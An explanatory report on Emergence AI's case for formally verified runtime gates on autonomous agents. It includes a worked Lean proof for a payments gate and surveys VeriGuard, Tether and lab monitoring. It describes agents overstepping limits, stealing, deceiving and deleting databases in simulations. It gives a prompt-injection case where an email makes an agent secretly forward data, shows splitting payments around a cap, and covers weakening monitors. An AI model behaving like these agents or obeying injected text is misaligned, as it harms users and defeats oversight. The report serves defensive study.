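# Emergence AI's call for formally verified guardrails on autonomous agents

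## What Emergence AI argued in May 2026

Emergence AI is a New York company that builds autonomous software agents for businesses. In May 2026 it published the results of Emergence World, a simulation in which agents run by different AI models lived in virtual towns for 15 days. Citing the results, the company argued that the protections inside AI models cannot keep agents within bounds over long periods, and that agents that move money, run networks or steer machines therefore need a separate safety layer based on mathematical proof. The business-technology outlet Verdict reported the argument that month and listed finance, telecoms, robotics, drones and vehicles as the fields it concerns.

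The proposal combines language-model agents with formal verification, two kinds of engineering that have had little to do with each other. Language-model agents are a few years old and generate output probabilistically. Formal verification has its foundations in the 1970s, and chip designers rely on it because they usually cannot repair a chip after it leaves the factory.

### Agents, safeguards and proofs

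A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is an LLM that software runs in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the latest state of its task, then chooses an action. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats.

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do something outside the model, such as make a payment or edit a file. Ordinary software has to receive and execute each request, so engineers can put a check, called a runtime gate, between the request and its execution. The gate lets a tool call through only if stated conditions hold, for instance that a payment is under a limit and the payee is on an approved list.

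A model-level safeguard acts earlier, on the model or its text. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, write rules into its prompt (the standing instructions it receives at every step), and filter its inputs and outputs.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification in every case. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. Testing gives weaker assurance because it covers only the cases that somebody tried. Emergence AI's *Agentic AI for Enterprise Needs Much More than LLMs*, a post that was online by March 2026, illustrates the difference with an ordinary circuit for dividing numbers. Testing the circuit exhaustively would require 2¹²⁸ trials, and at one trial per nanosecond that would take longer than the universe has existed. A proof covers all of those inputs at once by reasoning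 about them symbolically.

The same post gives an office example. An employee asks an agent for every customer subscription active in the last quarter of 2024. By the firm's definition, a subscription is active on a given day if it began on or before that day and ends after it. The agent writes a database query that selects subscriptions with an end date up to 31 December. The query runs and the rows look plausible. A verifier then tries to prove that every row the query could select meets the definition, and it finds a counterexample, a subscription that ran from January 2020 to June 2022. The agent uses the counterexample to rewrite the query, and according to the post, the verifier accepts the new one.

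The rewritten query should not have passed, because it still admits a subscription that ended on 1 October, the first day of the quarter. Under the stated definition, that subscription was not active on any day of the quarter. A real proof tool would have rejected the query. The people who wrote the post missed the error, which is a better argument for machine checking than the one they meant the example to make. The conditions also cover only the rows that the query selects, so a query that returned nothing would pass. No tool would catch this second gap, because a proof shows only that the query meets the conditions specified.

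Emergence AI's preferred tool is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies each step of a proof. A verified guardrail is a runtime gate that comes with a proof of its own correctness, in Lean or another system.

### The claim and the simulation behind it

Satya Nitta, then Emergence AI's chief executive and before that head of cognitive sciences at IBM Research, told Verdict that relying on LLM-based agents alone at the core of financial networks, telecom platforms, humanoid robots, drones and vehicles was "a fundamentally flawed approach". Nitta said "no amount of model-level guardrails" would stop such systems from becoming unpredictable over time, even under strict rules, and proposed a separate safety layer based on formal verification of the environment in which the agent operates. The proof would cover what the software around the neural network allows, but not the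 network itself, which would remain as unpredictable as before.

Nitta calls the combination of neural networks and formal methods "neuroformal". In a later interview with Verdict's Shivam Mishra, online by June 2026, Nitta described a scaffold that would constrain an agent's actions, verify its decisions and govern its use of tools with mathematical certainty, so that the language model could remain creative "within an envelope of correctness".

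Emergence AI's evidence was the Emergence World simulation, which put ten agents into each of five copies of the same town. Four copies ran on a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth ran on a mixture. All five had the same roles, tools and rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The Claude town recorded no crimes in 15 days, while the Gemini town recorded 683 and the Grok town recorded 183 before all its agents died about four days in. In the mixed town, however, agents running on Claude committed a few thefts and acts of intimidation.

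### The argument in steps

Nitta's interviews and the technical paper on the simulation, by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, yield an argument with three premises.

1. Companies will run agents for weeks or months at a time, among other agents that they neither built nor control.
2. Over such periods, and in such company, an agent's behaviour drifts.
3. Training and written instructions are soft constraints: they make a forbidden action less likely but leave the agent able to take it.
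4. Therefore software outside the model must enforce the limits that matter.

Akkil and colleagues' first premise is a forecast that businesses will continuously run fleets of customer-service agents, research assistants and agents that manage infrastructure. They reject the alternative of having a person approve each action, arguing that review would slow the system to human speed and so give up the autonomy the company was paying for.

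Akkil and colleagues offer a mechanism for the second premise. A long-running agent accumulates context, rewrites its own memory and takes in feedback from the agents around it, and small biases can compound through each of these channels. They call one part of this normative drift, in which the behaviour of neighbouring agents changes how an agent keeps to rules. Nitta also pointed Mishra to coding agents outside the simulation that overstep their declared limits, leak sensitive data or delete databases.

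The simulated towns happen to illustrate the third premise because they contained both kinds of constraint. Software enforced the rule that agents could vote only in the town hall, so a vote from anywhere else failed, whatever the agent's reasoning. The ban on arson existed only as text in the town's constitution, the prompt and the arson tool's description, and the tool itself worked. Akkil and colleagues also cite published impossibility theorems about alignment training and filtering as theoretical support.

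If all three premises are true, they support a runtime gate but not yet a verified one, because none of them establishes that the gate needs a proof. A bank could satisfy the conclusion as it stands with an ordinary permission check, tested in the ordinary way.

Emergence AI supplies the missing step in its earlier post, which gives two reasons. The first is that agents act continuously and some of their actions are irreversible, so a company has to establish that an action is correct before the agent takes it, rather than patch the software after it fails. The second is that human review becomes more expensive with every action an agent takes, whereas the cost of formal verification depends on the number of rules. The company calls verification the only mechanism of which this is true. The cost argument is strong against human review but fails against an ordinary permission check, since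 a spending limit in plain code also costs about the same to maintain whether it screens a hundred payments or a million. The case for proofs in particular therefore has to rest on the first reason, and depends on how often conventional checks let the wrong action through and how much damage follows.

### A strong version and a weak one

Emergence AI's claims vary in strength. Its statements in Verdict are absolute. "No amount" rules out better training and better filters as well as the present ones, and Nitta repeated the sentence almost word for word to Mishra some weeks later. The same interview also includes the milder claims that LLM-based systems "alone" are not sufficient as the core control layer, and that the study is "early research" in which prompts, memory design and incentives may matter too.

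*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own blog post on the study, is slightly more cautious. The company writes that there "appears to be" no reliable way to bound agents fully by purely neural means, and that formally verified architectures must become a "foundational layer" of future autonomous systems. It declines to present its observations as causal claims about the underlying models. In a July interview with the French business site Journal du Net, *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), Nitta said the great unknown is whether long-term autonomy is possible at all with systems built only on LLMs. He said the purpose of Emergence World, by then in its second season, is to find out.

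The technical paper has the most modest recommendation. In section 7.3 Akkil and colleagues ask for defence in depth, the old security principle of stacking several imperfect barriers, and they list four:

- model-level alignment, meaning the training that makes a model want to keep the rules;
- the design of the environment, which settles what actions are possible in the first place;
- governance and oversight of the whole population of agents;
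- external instrumentation, meaning logs and measurements taken from outside.

The paper gives the most weight to environment design, the layer that includes runtime gates, though it also includes model-level alignment. Akkil and colleagues consider a gate with machine-checked conditions the most direct answer to the impossibility theorems. But they present formal conditions as a stronger form of a pattern that also has weaker forms, including their own town-hall rule.

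According to the paper, no combination of training and filtering can provide a sufficient safety guarantee for a capable general-purpose model. Nitta's claim in Verdict in May, as worded, goes further. A safeguard that failed once in ten million actions would not be a guarantee, but it would be adequate for many businesses. Nitta denied that any model-level safeguard could be even that reliable over a long run.

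Emergence AI's argument therefore contains two claims. The strong version is that model-level safeguards cannot keep long-running agents within bounds, however good they become, so agents in high-stakes fields need verified guardrails. The weak version is that model-level safeguards are useful but guarantee nothing, so a sensible operator adds gates, oversight and logging, with proofs where practical. The weak version is close to ordinary security practice. This report tests the strong version because it reached the press and because only it implies that well-made permissions without proofs are not enough for a bank. The weak version may well hold even if the strong one fails.

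### What Nitta told companies to do

Asked what businesses could do immediately, Nitta gave Mishra a list of measures that did not include proofs. He said companies should begin with narrow use cases, clear permissions and few tools. They should monitor agents closely, keep people in charge of them and preserve detailed audit trails. They should also test agents over long periods instead of in short demonstrations, and alongside agents built on other models, because behaviour can change in a mixed setting.

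This advice is sound under either version of the claim, and a company could follow all of it without buying anything from Emergence AI. But it is in tension with the first premise, because the technical paper rules out continuous human oversight as a remedy at scale. The two are consistent if the advice is for the present, while deployments are small enough for people to watch, and the verified layer is for later. Nitta did not say when companies should move from one to the other.

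### The company's interest in the answer

Emergence AI sells the remedy it recommends. Nitta founded the company with Ravi Kokku and Sharad Sundararajan, two other former IBM researchers, and he and Kokku both co-wrote the technical paper. Its first products, released in 2024, were a web-browsing agent and a system for coordinating agents. Emergence AI's *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on* now describes the company's business as supplying the infrastructure that keeps autonomous systems within verified bounds. Its home page, *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems*, advertises "formally verified, risk-managed agent networks". The label "neuroformal" is now used for the company as well as the method. SEMI's *Emergence*, an entry in the semiconductor industry association's members' directory, introduces it as "a neuroformal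 AI company".

In September 2025 the investment firm Russell AI Labs announced a $300 million stake in Emergence AI, which had by then raised more than $125 million of venture capital. In March 2026 the company opened a research laboratory in Bengaluru, with plans for 500 scientists and engineers within three to four years and a programme to train people in Lean. It announced Ian Eslick as chief executive on 6 August 2026, according to its press list, *Emergence coverage*. Nitta became executive chairman and chief scientist, according to *Satya Nitta*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

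Emergence AI was already advocating formal verification before it published the simulation. The company had called it "not optional" in the earlier blog post. In the press release for the Bengaluru laboratory, *Emergence Launches India's First Frontier AI Lab for Autonomous Agents*, it put a "formally verified control architecture" at the centre of its approach, two months before the simulation appeared. The simulation then gave the company a vivid example of the problem that formal verification was meant to solve.

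Engineers often build a demonstration of a problem they already believe in, and there is nothing improper in that order of events. But it means that a firm with a settled answer designed the towns, decided what to count as a crime and picked the one run per town whose figures it published. Outsiders need to review those choices, and the company has made that easier by releasing its prompts, configurations and logs. The pilots of the method that Nitta described to Mishra are in chip design and manufacturing, and the Bengaluru laboratory's page, Emergence AI's *Building Verified Autonomous Systems for Mission-Critical AI*, lists semiconductors and data pipelines as its initial focus. Applying the method to robots, drones and vehicles is an extrapolation from those fields.

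None of this refutes the argument, because whether agents drift and whether a written rule can constrain them do not depend on who profits from the answer. People with no such product to sell also support formal verification. In a programme thesis for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body, Nora Ammann (2026) proposes using AI to increase the speed, scale and scope of formal verification. Ammann starts from a different worry, though, which is that agents now write software far faster than anyone can check that it is correct. That would be a reason to want more proofs even if model-level safeguards worked fairly well.

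## How a formally verified guardrail works

A runtime gate is ordinary software, so engineers can prove things about it that nobody can yet prove about a large neural network. The method is simple enough to work through in full for a small case.

### From request to payment

Consider an agent that pays a company's suppliers. The model reads an invoice and produces a request to pay a named supplier a stated amount. Software then handles the request in this order:

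1. A parser turns the model's text into a tool call with fixed fields, here a payee and an amount, and discards anything that does not fit.
2. The gate looks up the facts that its conditions refer to, such as the list of approved payees and the total paid so far that day. These come from the gate's own records and not from the agent.
3. The gate evaluates its conditions.
4. If they all hold, the gate adds the amount to the day's total and then sends the payment to the bank.
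5. If any of them fails, the gate sends nothing and leaves the total alone. The agent gets a refusal, usually with a reason, and can propose something else.

Only the gate holds the bank credentials. An agent with its own copy could simply pay without going through the gate.

The order within step 4 matters because a gate that paid first and recorded the payment afterwards could crash in between and lose count of money already spent. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that deducts from the agent's quota before calling the tool. If the tool then fails, the deduction stands, which wastes some of the allowance but is better than losing count of spending.

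A company could instead put the same limits in the agent's prompt. The model would read "never pay more than $2,000 at once" along with the invoice, the supplier's emails and everything else in its context, and all of that text would influence its output. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent will read. *Guardians of the Agents*, a 2025 article by Erik Meijer, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise her inbox. One email tells the agent to forward the summary to an outside address without mentioning it, and the agent complies. A gate that compares the payment amount with $2,000 gives the same result for a given amount, whatever other text the invoice contains.

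Akkil and colleagues call the code version an affordance gate, where an affordance is an action that the environment makes possible. With such a gate, they write, "the runtime makes the misuse uncallable". The simplest way to do this is to leave a dangerous tool off the agent's list of tools, so the agent cannot request it. But a payments agent needs its payment tool, so the gate has to allow or block each call based on its arguments. The agent can still request $50,000, but the request has no effect.

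None of this slows the agent down noticeably. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for compiling written company policies into gates, reports an average of 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 replayed tool calls. It compares the gates with a second language model that reviewed each action before it changed anything. The second model required 347 extra model calls across 250 simulated tasks, and the agent did not complete significantly more or fewer tasks with it than with the gates. Several systems without proofs, such as CaMeL and AgentSpec, also put deterministic checks on tool calls.

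### The payments example in full

Suppose the company allows the agent to pay only approved payees, at most $2,000 per payment and at most $10,000 per day. Write *t* for the total that the gate has approved so far today, *p* for the payee and *a* for the amount. The gate allows a request exactly when

*p* is on the approved list, and 0 < *a* ≤ 2,000, and *t* + *a* ≤ 10,000.

After an allowed payment the total becomes *t* + *a*. After a refusal it stays at *t*, and at midnight it returns to zero.

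The company wants to know that *t* never exceeds 10,000. A property that holds at the start and that every later event preserves is an invariant, and the standard way to prove one is by induction:

- **Start.** The day opens with *t* = 0, which is below 10,000.
- **Allowed payment.** The new total is *t* + *a*. The gate allowed the payment only because *t* + *a* ≤ 10,000, so the new total is within the limit.
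- **Refusal.** The total does not change, so if it was within the limit before, it still is.
- **Midnight.** The total becomes zero.

No other event touches the total. The invariant therefore holds after one event, after two, and after any number.

The proof is short because the gate checks almost exactly what the company wants to be true. A production gate would be harder to verify because it might also handle refunds, corrections, several currencies and a second payment tool, each of which would add a case to the proof. A proof checker rejects the proof until it covers every case, whereas a test suite can pass because nobody thought to test refunds.

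The company wants to limit the money it pays out, but *t* is only a counter. Let *m* be the money that has gone out under today's approvals. The gate raises the counter before it sends a payment, so *m* ≤ *t* ≤ 10,000. This assumes that every payment passes through the gate and that the gate handles one request at a time. Shivakumar and colleagues also make the second assumption in their formal results. Suppose the total stands at $8,000 and two requests for $2,000 each arrive together. If the gate checks both before it updates the total, each check gives exactly $10,000, both payments go through, and the company has paid $12,000.

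The condition that *a* must be more than zero is necessary. Without it, the agent could request a payment of −$2,000, which is under both limits. The counter would fall by 2,000 and make room for more spending. It would still be possible to prove that *t* never exceeds 10,000, but the counter would no longer match the money spent. An attempt to prove *m* ≤ *t* would expose the mistake.

Here is one day's sequence of requests.

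| Request | Gate's decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 to supplier A (approved) | Pay | $1,800 |
| $2,500 to supplier A | Refuse: over $2,000 | $1,800 |
| $1,250 to supplier A | Pay | $3,050 |
| $1,250 to supplier A | Pay | $4,300 |
| $900 to an account not on the list | Refuse: payee not approved | $4,300 |
| $2,000 to supplier B (approved) | Pay | $6,300 |
| $2,000 to supplier B | Pay | $8,300 |
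| $2,000 to supplier B | Refuse: total would be $10,300 | $8,300 |
| $1,700 to supplier B | Pay | $10,000 |
| $1 to supplier A | Refuse: total would be $10,001 | $10,000 |

After the gate refused a payment of $2,500, the agent split it into two payments of $1,250, and the gate allowed both. The gate worked correctly, because the rules do not forbid splitting. If the company wanted the per-payment limit to stop large sums from reaching one supplier, it needed a limit per supplier. Splitting a payment does not get around the daily limit, which applies to the total paid that day.

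### Why the model's behaviour does not matter

The induction covers every payee and amount that a request could contain, so it holds regardless of how the agent's model arrived at the request. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) build this independence into their method with a "havoc oracle", which represents the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action the format allows. The verifier must then prove that the surrounding software follows the policy for every possible sequence of these actions.

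The induction addresses Nitta's worry about long runs because it covers sequences of any length, including those in which an agent behaves well for two weeks and then drifts. It also covers an agent that other agents have corrupted, or a more capable model that the company installs next year. Model-level safeguards have to be tested again for each new model, but the proof about the gate stays valid until somebody changes the gate.

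The guarantee covers only conditions that the gate can compute from the request and its own records. Moon and Varshney call such properties boundary-enforceable. Truthfulness and deception are excluded because they depend on what the agent's words mean. In the payments example, an agent fooled by a forged invoice can still send an approved supplier $2,000 for goods that never arrived. At five payments a day, the loss would reach $300,000 over a thirty-day month. The company can calculate this figure in advance and decide whether it is acceptable.

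### Solvers and proof assistants

Engineers have two main kinds of tool for producing such proofs. The first, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. To prove a property, an engineer uses the solver to look for a counterexample. In the conference talk *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) compares this to proving that all swans are white by searching for one that is not.

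For the payments gate, the engineer asks the solver for a total *t* and an amount *a* such that *t* is at most 10,000, the gate's conditions hold, and *t* + *a* is more than 10,000. The gate's last condition, *t* + *a* ≤ 10,000, contradicts the final requirement, so the solver reports that no such values exist, which proves the allowed-payment case of the induction. If the programmer had mistakenly written *t* ≤ 10,000 instead, the solver would return a counterexample, such as *t* = 9,000 and *a* = 2,000, and the programmer could see what was wrong.

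With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes out the proof and a small program called the kernel checks it. The central part of the payments proof looks like this:

```lean
def step (t a : Nat) (approved : Bool) : Nat :=
  if approved = true ∧ 0 < a ∧ a ≤ 2000 ∧ t + a ≤ 10000
  then t + a else t

theorem stays_within (t a : Nat) (approved : Bool)
    (h : t ≤ 10000) : step t a approved ≤ 10000 := by
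  unfold step
  split <;> omega
```

The first block defines how the gate updates the total. The second states and proves that if the total is within the limit before a request, it is within the limit afterwards. The command `split` separates the allowed case from the refused one, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, proves both. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero upwards, so a payment cannot be negative. A further short induction extends the result to whole sequences of requests.

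Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, combines the two approaches. The programmer writes conditions beside the code, Dafny turns them into questions for a solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver can't complete a proof. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of another talk by Meijer, contrasts Dafny's automated verification with the explicit proofs that Lean requires, but notes that Lean also has automation.

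Engineers use Lean or Dafny in this way when they write or change the gate. At runtime the gate only has to run, and simple limits leave nothing more to prove. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a more elaborate arrangement for trading agents, in which the software turns every proposed trade into a mathematical conjecture and executes the trade only if Lean's kernel proves that it satisfies the firm's rules. But when the gate has the trade's value and the firm's limit, the conjecture is a comparison of two numbers, which any programming language can do. To support its claim of speed, the paper cites a figure of 5 microseconds from Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. That figure is the average time to evaluate a request against a model written in Lean, which is a different task from finding a proof.

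Solving at runtime is worthwhile when the agent submits something that covers many cases at once, because a gate cannot check it by plugging in numbers. The database query in Emergence AI's office example could select any number of rows, and a plan with branches could proceed in many ways.

### Systems built so far

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They proved that, in its main loop, the agent reads files only inside one designated folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a fixed number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and the proof, and Dafny checked them. Proofs on this scale once took specialists a great deal of labour. In four runs over two sample applications, Dafny verified every path through the software, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million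 tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure usage.

One of Moon and Varshney's experiments shows how a proof can succeed without establishing anything useful. They let the model that wrote the specification also read the application's source code. The second application kept its own list of the documents it had read, but their template had no field for that list. The model left the template's list of tool calls empty, so the statement that every tool call was on the approved list was true only because there were no calls to check. Dafny accepted it, as did three automatic checks they had added to catch bad specifications, and the document reads went unguarded.

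Moon and Varshney's result also depends on an assumption they call effect exclusivity, that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified code. The proof takes this for granted, along with the rest of its trusted base: the policy itself, Dafny and its compiler, and the small piece of code that hands the model's actions to the verified loop. If the agent can reach the network by some other route, or exploit a fault in the operating system, the theorem remains true but offers no protection. For this reason, they recommend running the verified framework inside a conventional sandbox. They also warn against giving the agent broad tools. PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action, but if one of an agent's permitted actions were "run any command", the agent could do almost anything without violating the policy.

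*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a safety request in plain language. A language model turns the request into a Python policy function and formal conditions that the function must meet. The system clears up ambiguities, with the user's help if available, and tests the code. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the conditions, and any error goes back to the language model for another attempt. Once the proof succeeds, the function screens the agent's actions as they happen.

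Agent Security Bench is a collection of attacks on agents in ten settings. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time against an undefended agent and never against one with VeriGuard. The agent with VeriGuard also completed 63.3% of its legitimate tasks, up from 42.1% without a defence. Miculicich and colleagues also tried asking a language model directly whether each action complied with the policy. That stopped every attack too, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. VeriGuard's advantage in this test was therefore that it let more legitimate work continue. In the researchers' breakdown, the earlier stages had already reduced successful attacks to zero before formal verification, so the proofs could not improve security on this benchmark and may have contributed little to task completion either.

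The gate can also fail because of its inputs. In these experiments, a language model extracted the policy function's arguments from the agent's data at runtime. Nagini's proof covers what the function does with its arguments but not whether the arguments are right. In the payments example, the equivalent mistake would be to have a model read the invoice and supply the amount, when the gate could take the amount from the payment request itself. A verified function can still make wrong decisions if its rules or inputs are wrong. On Mind2Web-SC, a test of whether web agents respect restrictions on particular users, VeriGuard made the correct decision in 95% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

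The VeriGuard experiments clearly support enforcement. When the system only alerted the agent to a violation and asked for a new plan, an average of 11.9% of attacks still succeeded. When it also halted the offending tool call, the figure fell to about zero.

Emergence AI's *AGENL* (2026) is closer to the company's own plans, though it is a hackathon project rather than a product. Participants built it in April 2026 at a Lean event the company sponsored at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. A user writes a contract that lists which tools an agent may use freely, which it may never use, and which need a person's confirmation. The contract for an agent that handles computer failures, for instance, allows database queries, forbids restarting a server, and requires confirmation before the agent pages an engineer.

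The project includes 57 theorems that Lean has checked. Some are about information flow, such as the theorem that secret data cannot pass to a public destination. Others are about particular contracts in a space mission demonstration, such as the theorems that launch approval is on an agent's forbidden list and that it is not on the allowed list. A reader could confirm these two by looking at the lists, but Lean rechecks them each time somebody edits a contract.

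The larger difficulty is that the theorems are about the contracts, not the separate Python code that enforces them at runtime. The last item on the project's roadmap is to connect the Lean proofs to live agent execution. Until that is done, a bug in the Python code could allow a forbidden tool call even though all 57 theorems hold. The documentation nevertheless describes such calls as "proven impossible".

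Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere demonstrated in November that this connection is feasible. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) wrote their gate in Lean, so the definition used in their proofs is also the program that makes the decisions. Tether is for agents that type commands into a computer terminal, where the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. The system runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network traffic. It records what the command did and makes the changes real only if the policy permits them.

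Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory also applies its "sensitive" label to the report. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack whose effects it could trace, with false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. However, its trusted base is large and includes the operating system's kernel, the sandbox, and the component that infers what a command did from low-level events.

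### Others who argue for proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out a general programme for guarantees of this kind two years before Emergence AI called for them. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Like Emergence AI, the paper argues that testing is insufficient, and points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. It compares AI safety to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and failures became rare only once engineers had a better theory of structures.

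The paper "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes a guaranteed-safe system as having three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for much more than a runtime gate. They want guarantees about consequences, including harm to people, and they require the world model to include every future effect that bears on the specification. The payments gate has a world model of sorts, a list of payees and a running total, so its proof takes only a few lines. If the company wanted a guarantee that the agent's payments would never leave it unable to meet its payroll, the world model would also have to cover customers who pay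 late, and an accurate result would be a probability. Emergence AI's statements sometimes suggest a similar ambition, particularly where they mention robots and vehicles, but the systems built so far for software agents offer guarantees about the agent's requests, not their consequences.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved away from verified "gatekeepers" since it began funding work in this area. In its original thesis, from early 2024, it hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind them. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Because AI had advanced faster than expected, the programme also moved £18 million from training specialised models to building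 verification tools. It is now mainly interested in checking what AI produces, including software, chip designs and scientific models. Ammann attributes the change to politics and the pace of progress, and does not cite any technical failure of gatekeepers.

Meijer, who helped design the programming language C#, has the view of the danger closest to Emergence AI's, but he disagrees about when to check agents' actions. He would treat agents as unsafe until proven safe. He objects that a monitor that examines actions one at a time may step in only after earlier actions have done part of the damage. Instead, he would have the agent write its whole plan as a program, which would be verified before it runs. The agent can also supply the proof, which nobody has to take on trust because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Meijer compares this to a sudoku, which is hard to solve but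 easy to check. Researchers developed the underlying technique, proof-carrying code, in the 1990s.

Suppose the payments agent plans to pay 12 approved suppliers $1,000 each, which would exceed its spending limit. A runtime gate would allow the first ten payments and block the last two. Meijer's verifier calculates the $12,000 total and rejects the plan before any money moves, so the agent or its manager can choose which suppliers to pay.

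Checking the whole plan also gives some protection against prompt injection. The agent sets its steps before it reads any untrusted material, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step. What the plan does can still depend on what the agent reads. AI Engineer's write-up includes a small Lean program that reads a file and reports its length, with a proof that the program deletes nothing, regardless of what the file contains.

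However, the verifier needs precise instructions. Meijer describes a user who asks to delete two named text files. The model's plan would delete every text file in the folder, which does remove those two. The plan fails verification only if the specification also requires all other files to remain.

Meijer concedes that nobody has formally measured whether agents do their jobs as well when they must plan in advance. He would also keep runtime checks for conditions that a verifier cannot settle beforehand, which can include the daily limit. If two agents share the $10,000 limit, a plan to spend $6,000 may pass the verifier at nine o'clock but exceed what is left at ten because the other agent has spent $5,000.

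## The rival views: safer models with monitoring, or permissions without proofs

Two other approaches compete with verified guardrails. AI laboratories put much of their safety effort into training and testing the models themselves, then monitoring them in use. Other researchers agree with Emergence AI that limits belong outside the model, but enforce them with ordinary permissions and tested code.

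### Safer models with monitoring

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from a governance research centre, groups developers' current protections into five practices. To shape the model, developers filter dangerous material out of its training data and train it further afterwards. They test it before release to help decide whether to release it and on what conditions. Once it is in use, they monitor it and control who gets access.

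OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists three safeguards: alignment training to make harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, monitoring to detect them when they happen, and security measures to limit what the model can access or affect. The company therefore does not expect training alone to keep a model within bounds, and Nitta's objection to model-level guardrails applies to only part of its approach.

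The general approach is empirical. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science and says the company learns from "iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". OpenAI releases a model, watches what goes wrong, and uses the findings to improve the next round of training and tests. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which it began to rewrite in August 2026, the company withholds a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

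The monitoring that OpenAI introduced that summer starts with activation classifiers, detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

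Half an hour would be too slow for the payments agent, because the money would already have left the account. But OpenAI designed these procedures for research and training, and has since added faster controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the safeguards into three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, isolated environments with little or no outside access. When its staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

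According to a Japanese news report on the November document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models offline, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The total delay also depends on how quickly the monitoring notices the problem.

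There is good evidence that model-level safeguards can improve. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. According to a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system they tested still had some vulnerability. The result concerns resistance to expert attackers and does not show how an agent behaves after two weeks of work when nobody is attacking it. On that question, supporters of model-level safeguards can point to Emergence AI's own Claude town, which recorded no crimes.

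### Why judgement might be necessary

The best argument for relying on the model is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Suppose an approved supplier sends the payments agent a $1,900 invoice for forty office chairs, and the company has twelve employees. The payee is on the list and the amount is under both limits, so the gate allows the payment. A well-trained model might flag the order as too large and ask someone to check it. The company could add a rule about chairs, but that wouldn't prevent mistakes about other things.

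Judgement also matters when the problem lies in a combination of actions. OpenAI describes a long-running model whose steps could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome the company would not have approved. OpenAI concluded that a safety system must check not only whether each action is allowed but also "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" It paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to review whole runs. The split payment in the payments example is a simple version of this problem. A monitor that reads the day's history could recognise it without a rule about splitting.

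Emergence AI could reply that a company can use both a gate and a monitor, and that the gate limits the damage when the model's judgement fails. Both points are true. In the chairs example, the gate limits the loss to $10,000 a day, and the model's judgement determines how much of that the company wastes. A company that cares mostly about avoiding ruin will value the gate, while a better model will be more useful to one that worries about frequent small errors.

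Monitors can catch more than rule violations. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of strategies nobody approved. The main difficulty is that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A company that depends on monitoring therefore cannot assume that its monitors will work as well as they have in the past.

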